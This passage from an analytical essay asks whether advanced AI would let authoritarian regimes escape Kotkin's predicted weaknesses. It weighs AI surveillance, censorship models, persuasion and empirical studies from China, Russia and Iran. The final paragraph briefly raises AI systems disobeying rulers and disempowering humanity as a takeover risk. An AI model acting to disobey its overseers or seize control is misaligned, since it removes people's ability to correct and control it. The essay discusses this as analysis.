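Rulers may also fail to learn what they need to know from surveillance. Kotkin and Gross say that the communist establishments could not gather or process even elementary information about their countries, despite "ubiquitous surveillance". Even loyal officials had reasons to lie in their reports. Wiretapping and informing were so common that members of the elite often hesitated to socialise with each other. Officials also preferred less able subordinates, who were less likely to replace them.

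That claim is about the Soviet bloc. Kotkin says less about today's regimes. He says that they put up a front of unity, that people hide their doubts, and that many officials are secretly resentful. That Xi and Putin are badly informed about their own support is an inference from this, but a reasonable one, since people who have learned to profess loyalty will presumably also do so in front of a camera. But Kotkin warns against underestimating how well these security services can learn from their mistakes, and he thinks the Chinese party is better than the Soviet one was at getting local officials to perform.

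## Would advanced AI remove the weaknesses that Kotkin relies on?

Kotkin's doubts about technology rest on two weaknesses of authoritarian rulers: they depend on people who might disobey them, and they often don't know what those people think. Dario Amodei argues that AI could remove the first weakness. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that it could remove the second.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

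Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), accepts for today's autocracies Kotkin's premise that rulers need people to carry out their orders. He thinks this dependence restrains rulers, since people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". But he denies that a regime would still depend on people this way if it had "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a very large number of extremely capable AI systems.

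Amodei describes several tools that such a regime might use. Millions of armed drones could follow every citizen without relying on soldiers, who might refuse to shoot. AI could also read all the country's electronic messages and find disloyal groups while they were still small, which would stop a political bank run before it started. And a personal AI agent that got to know someone over years might talk them into almost any ideology. This last possibility contradicts another of Kotkin's premises, that technology cannot make people accept a regime. If Amodei is right about propaganda, a dictator might not need the drones, because his soldiers would believe in him.

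There is little evidence that propaganda can be this powerful. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that research on targeted messages has not found large effects so far. Her colleague Jennifer Pan doubts that the persuasion seen in experiments would carry over to real elections, where many parties compete for people's attention. Her argument applies less to China, where only one party is allowed to compete.

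Repression involves watching people, deciding what to do about them, and using force. AI has advanced much further in watching people than in using force.

In CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI and authoritarianism*, Patel estimates what AI surveillance might involve. He supposes that a model looks at one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. That makes 8,640 frames per camera per day, or about 315 trillion frames a year in total. If a frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units of data that AI companies charge for, and a million tokens cost ten cents, each frame would cost a hundredth of a cent and a year of watching would cost about $32 billion. If the price fell by a factor of ten, it would cost about $3 billion. Doing the same work with people, any of whom might look away, would take 30 million of them, each checking one frame a second for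 eight hours a day.

China has over 600 million cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), so the same exercise there would cost about $190 billion at the higher price. A real system would not need to check everything so often. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* (2026) describes Chinese cameras that send an alert when someone unfolds a banner, and software that recognises people by their walk from up to 50 metres away. Chinese internet companies used to employ thousands of censors to catch jokes that a list of banned words would miss. For example, users wrote "river crab", which sounds like the Chinese word for "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship. AI models now catch most of these jokes, and people mainly supervise the models.

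Russia is much further behind. By May 2026 it had connected only about 7% of its 15 million cameras to AI. The FSB, its main security service, ordered a system to identify activists and forecast protests, but the contractor never finished it. So a rich and competent state can automate most surveillance, but buying the technology isn't enough.

Decisions are partly automated. Schneier on Security predicts systems that will identify rule-breakers and fine them immediately. China came close to this during the pandemic with its health codes, which *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes in detail. Each person had a green, yellow or red status, and a change of colour could stop them from travelling or even leaving home.

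Kotkin thinks control over jobs, housing and school places is the most reliable part of authoritarian rule. Automating that control is probably a more immediate problem for his argument than the drones. An automated system could refuse someone a train ticket or a school place without any official having to agree, so fewer people could defect. But China still keeps people involved in the most sensitive decisions. Its rules for generative AI services require human review of politically sensitive functions.

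Force is the least automated of the three. Amodei himself writes that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. Iran shows how much a regime still depends on armed men. It had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

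Iran supports Lian's point that surveillance is not enforcement, but it gives Kotkin's argument little support, because enough of the enforcers obeyed. His premise that enforcers come from the society they repress also didn't hold for the foreign militias, which rulers could use without AI.

So Kotkin's first premise is still true of existing regimes, and Amodei's objection is about machines that don't exist yet. But Kotkin's claim that technological success is never permanent has to hold for those machines too.

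### Telling the ruler what people think

Harari argued in 2018 that AI favours central control. Dictatorships of the 20th century wanted to gather all information in one place, and he saw this as their main handicap because nobody could process it all. With AI, he wrote, it "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century". On this view, the communist establishments that Kotkin and Gross describe had the files but lacked the technology to process them.

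The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace disputed this in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) summarizes their argument that officials falsify the numbers that affect their careers, and that a model trained on false numbers will make false predictions. AI can also reinforce its own mistakes, for example by sending more police to a district because earlier patrols made more arrests there. Democracies have this problem too, but critics there can point it out publicly. Farrell admits that the 2022 essay offered "plausibility claims" rather than proof.

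Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University, tested a related idea. An authoritarian ruler wants to stop people from organising against him, but also to know how angry they are. If he punishes them for complaining, they stop telling him. Yang writes that the more a regime represses people, the less an AI model can learn from what they say. He calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

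Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. According to Farrell, giving it more of the same data barely helped, because people had already removed the interesting opinions from their posts. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped a lot.

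Roberts told Truex that in a crisis people may suddenly write things they had kept to themselves, and that a model that wasn't trained on such posts will be bad at censoring them. If so, AI censorship would work worst during a political bank run, when the ruler needs it most.

But Yang's experiment also suggests a remedy, taking data from freer countries. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang, 2023) argues that autocracies have the advantage here, because they can collect data from democracies, while democracies end up using data that repression has distorted. According to a more sceptical essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), coded speech on Weibo may not resemble anything on Twitter, so a model trained on one platform may miss coded speech on the other.

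Newer language models probably have less of this problem than the one Yang tested, since their training includes a huge amount of text from free countries. But they still can't read an opinion that nobody has expressed. Amodei thinks powerful AI might infer such opinions anyway and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never shown it by anything they said or did. No one has demonstrated this for a whole population.

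Anastasopoulos and Lian think no one will ever build a system that reliably predicts who is dangerous. Any system that makes such predictions needs a threshold for raising an alarm. With a low threshold it flags many innocent people, and with a high one it misses real opponents. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", and it is especially bad when opponents are rare. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then investigate about 1,000 people for each real threat or ignore most of the alarms.

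They say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, which seems too strong. A 99.999% accurate system would flag only about ten innocent people in the same million. Better AI could also do the follow-up investigations that now overwhelm the police. They argue more convincingly that such accuracy may be impossible, because people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and many people who join a protest had no plan to do so a week earlier. A dictator may also be willing to accuse innocent people, as Stalin was.

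Anastasopoulos and Lian use the dilemma to explain why China swings between tight and loose control, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Beijing judges local officials on whether their districts stay quiet, so the officials have good reason to be too strict. When their strictness causes enough anger, Beijing steps in, relaxes the rules and repairs the damage with propaganda.

Their main example is the end of China's zero-covid policy. The policy's health codes put some people in quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities demonstrated with blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. On 7 December Beijing announced the biggest easing of restrictions since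 the pandemic began, while police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

The example supports part of their argument. Automated control made people angry, and the cameras did not prevent the protests. But the health codes were meant to find infections rather than dissidents, and economic strain also pushed Beijing to change course. The reversal may even have been a good move for the party. The party gave most people what they wanted and punished a few before it had to find out whether soldiers would fire on a crowd.

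### Evidence that AI reduces protest

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an economic study of facial recognition in China. Its published version notes that there was "essentially" no existing evidence on whether AI helps a government keep political control. The study compared where unrest happened with what local governments bought. The data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

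The researchers found that governments bought more facial recognition technology after local unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Because richer places might have bought more cameras anyway, the researchers accounted for differences in wealth, and MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* reports that the result held.

They also found that the contracts led AI companies to innovate more. This goes against Kotkin's modernisation dilemma, because here the demand for repression helped to pay for the technology. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025) similarly says that the party has set up market mechanisms that encourage private companies to develop AI for censorship.

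These findings are compatible with Yang's. Facial recognition works well when the police already have a suspect's picture, and it doesn't need honest opinions as training data. It can deter people from joining a second protest even if the state doesn't know what they think.

The study does not settle the argument with Kotkin. He agrees that repression works while the enforcers cooperate, and the study measures protests rather than the loyalty of the police. People in a city without protests may be content or just frightened. The data also end two years before the blank-paper protests. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that Chinese people still protest about land seizures, unpaid wages and local corruption. So AI may reduce protest without coming close to ending it.

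Evidence from other countries is weaker. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Steven Feldstein and Shreya Joshi (2026) report that the average score on a measure of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and that the number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. They think AI is a big factor, partly because it has become cheap enough for poorer governments. But the measure also covers internet shutdowns and disinformation, and it tracks how much governments repress people rather than how well the repression works.

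Feldstein and Joshi also give cases where technology helped people oppose those in power. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones forced their leaders from office, and in Hungary new channels outside state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. But Hungarians could vote for an opposition, which the Chinese Communist Party does not allow its citizens to do.

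### What Kotkin's own theory predicts

If these regimes survive by suppressing political alternatives, as Kotkin says, AI could plausibly help them. An alternative usually starts when a few people find out that they agree, and automated surveillance is good at interrupting this. AI could also watch police and officials, who might otherwise discover how many of their colleagues want change.

AI may also make alternatives harder to imagine. Roberts told Truex that information is becoming centralised again, much as it was when everyone watched a few television channels. China can block ChatGPT, and most people will then use a Chinese model that the state can control. Pan found that Chinese models stopped answering questions on banned subjects after the government required them to. DeepSeek once deleted her whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall because it had touched on Mao.

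If AI does these things better than informers and newspaper censors did, Kotkin's theory predicts that dictatorships will last longer. He could still argue that they won't last forever, but a regime that would have fallen in 20 years might survive for 60, which would be effectively permanent for most people living under it. Longer survival might also make the eventual collapse more sudden, since people would have hidden their opinions for longer.

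Kotkin has not answered Amodei. The best reply open to him, reconstructed from his other work, has two parts.

The first is that someone must still control the machines. If drones replace an army, the ruler no longer has to worry about thousands of peasants in uniform, but he must trust the engineers and commanders who run the drones. One of them could do far more damage than a soldier who refuses to shoot. Amodei fears that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people seize power, and they could seize it from a dictator too. A ruler who divided his drones between rival agencies, as rulers now divide their security forces, would need more people to run them, any of whom could defect.

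Second, rulers die. Surveillance cannot determine who should inherit control of the system, and authoritarian regimes have few institutions that could. Rivals would each want that control, and the people running the system would have to choose whom to obey. Their choice would depend partly on who they thought had a right to rule, so legitimacy would matter again.

This reply is good, but it defends less than Kotkin originally claimed. It explains why a dictator could still lose power, perhaps to his own head of security, but not why the dictatorship would end. The Soviet system survived Stalin's death, the Chinese party survived Mao's, and North Korea has twice passed power from father to son. And if a few dozen people controlled all the force in a country, a crowd like the one in Petrograd would have far less influence over the outcome.

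An AI, like a human subordinate, might disobey the ruler, a risk Kotkin has not discussed. Amodei treats the danger that AI could disempower humanity as a separate problem in the same essay, and a dictator who handed his army over to AI would be more exposed to it than most.
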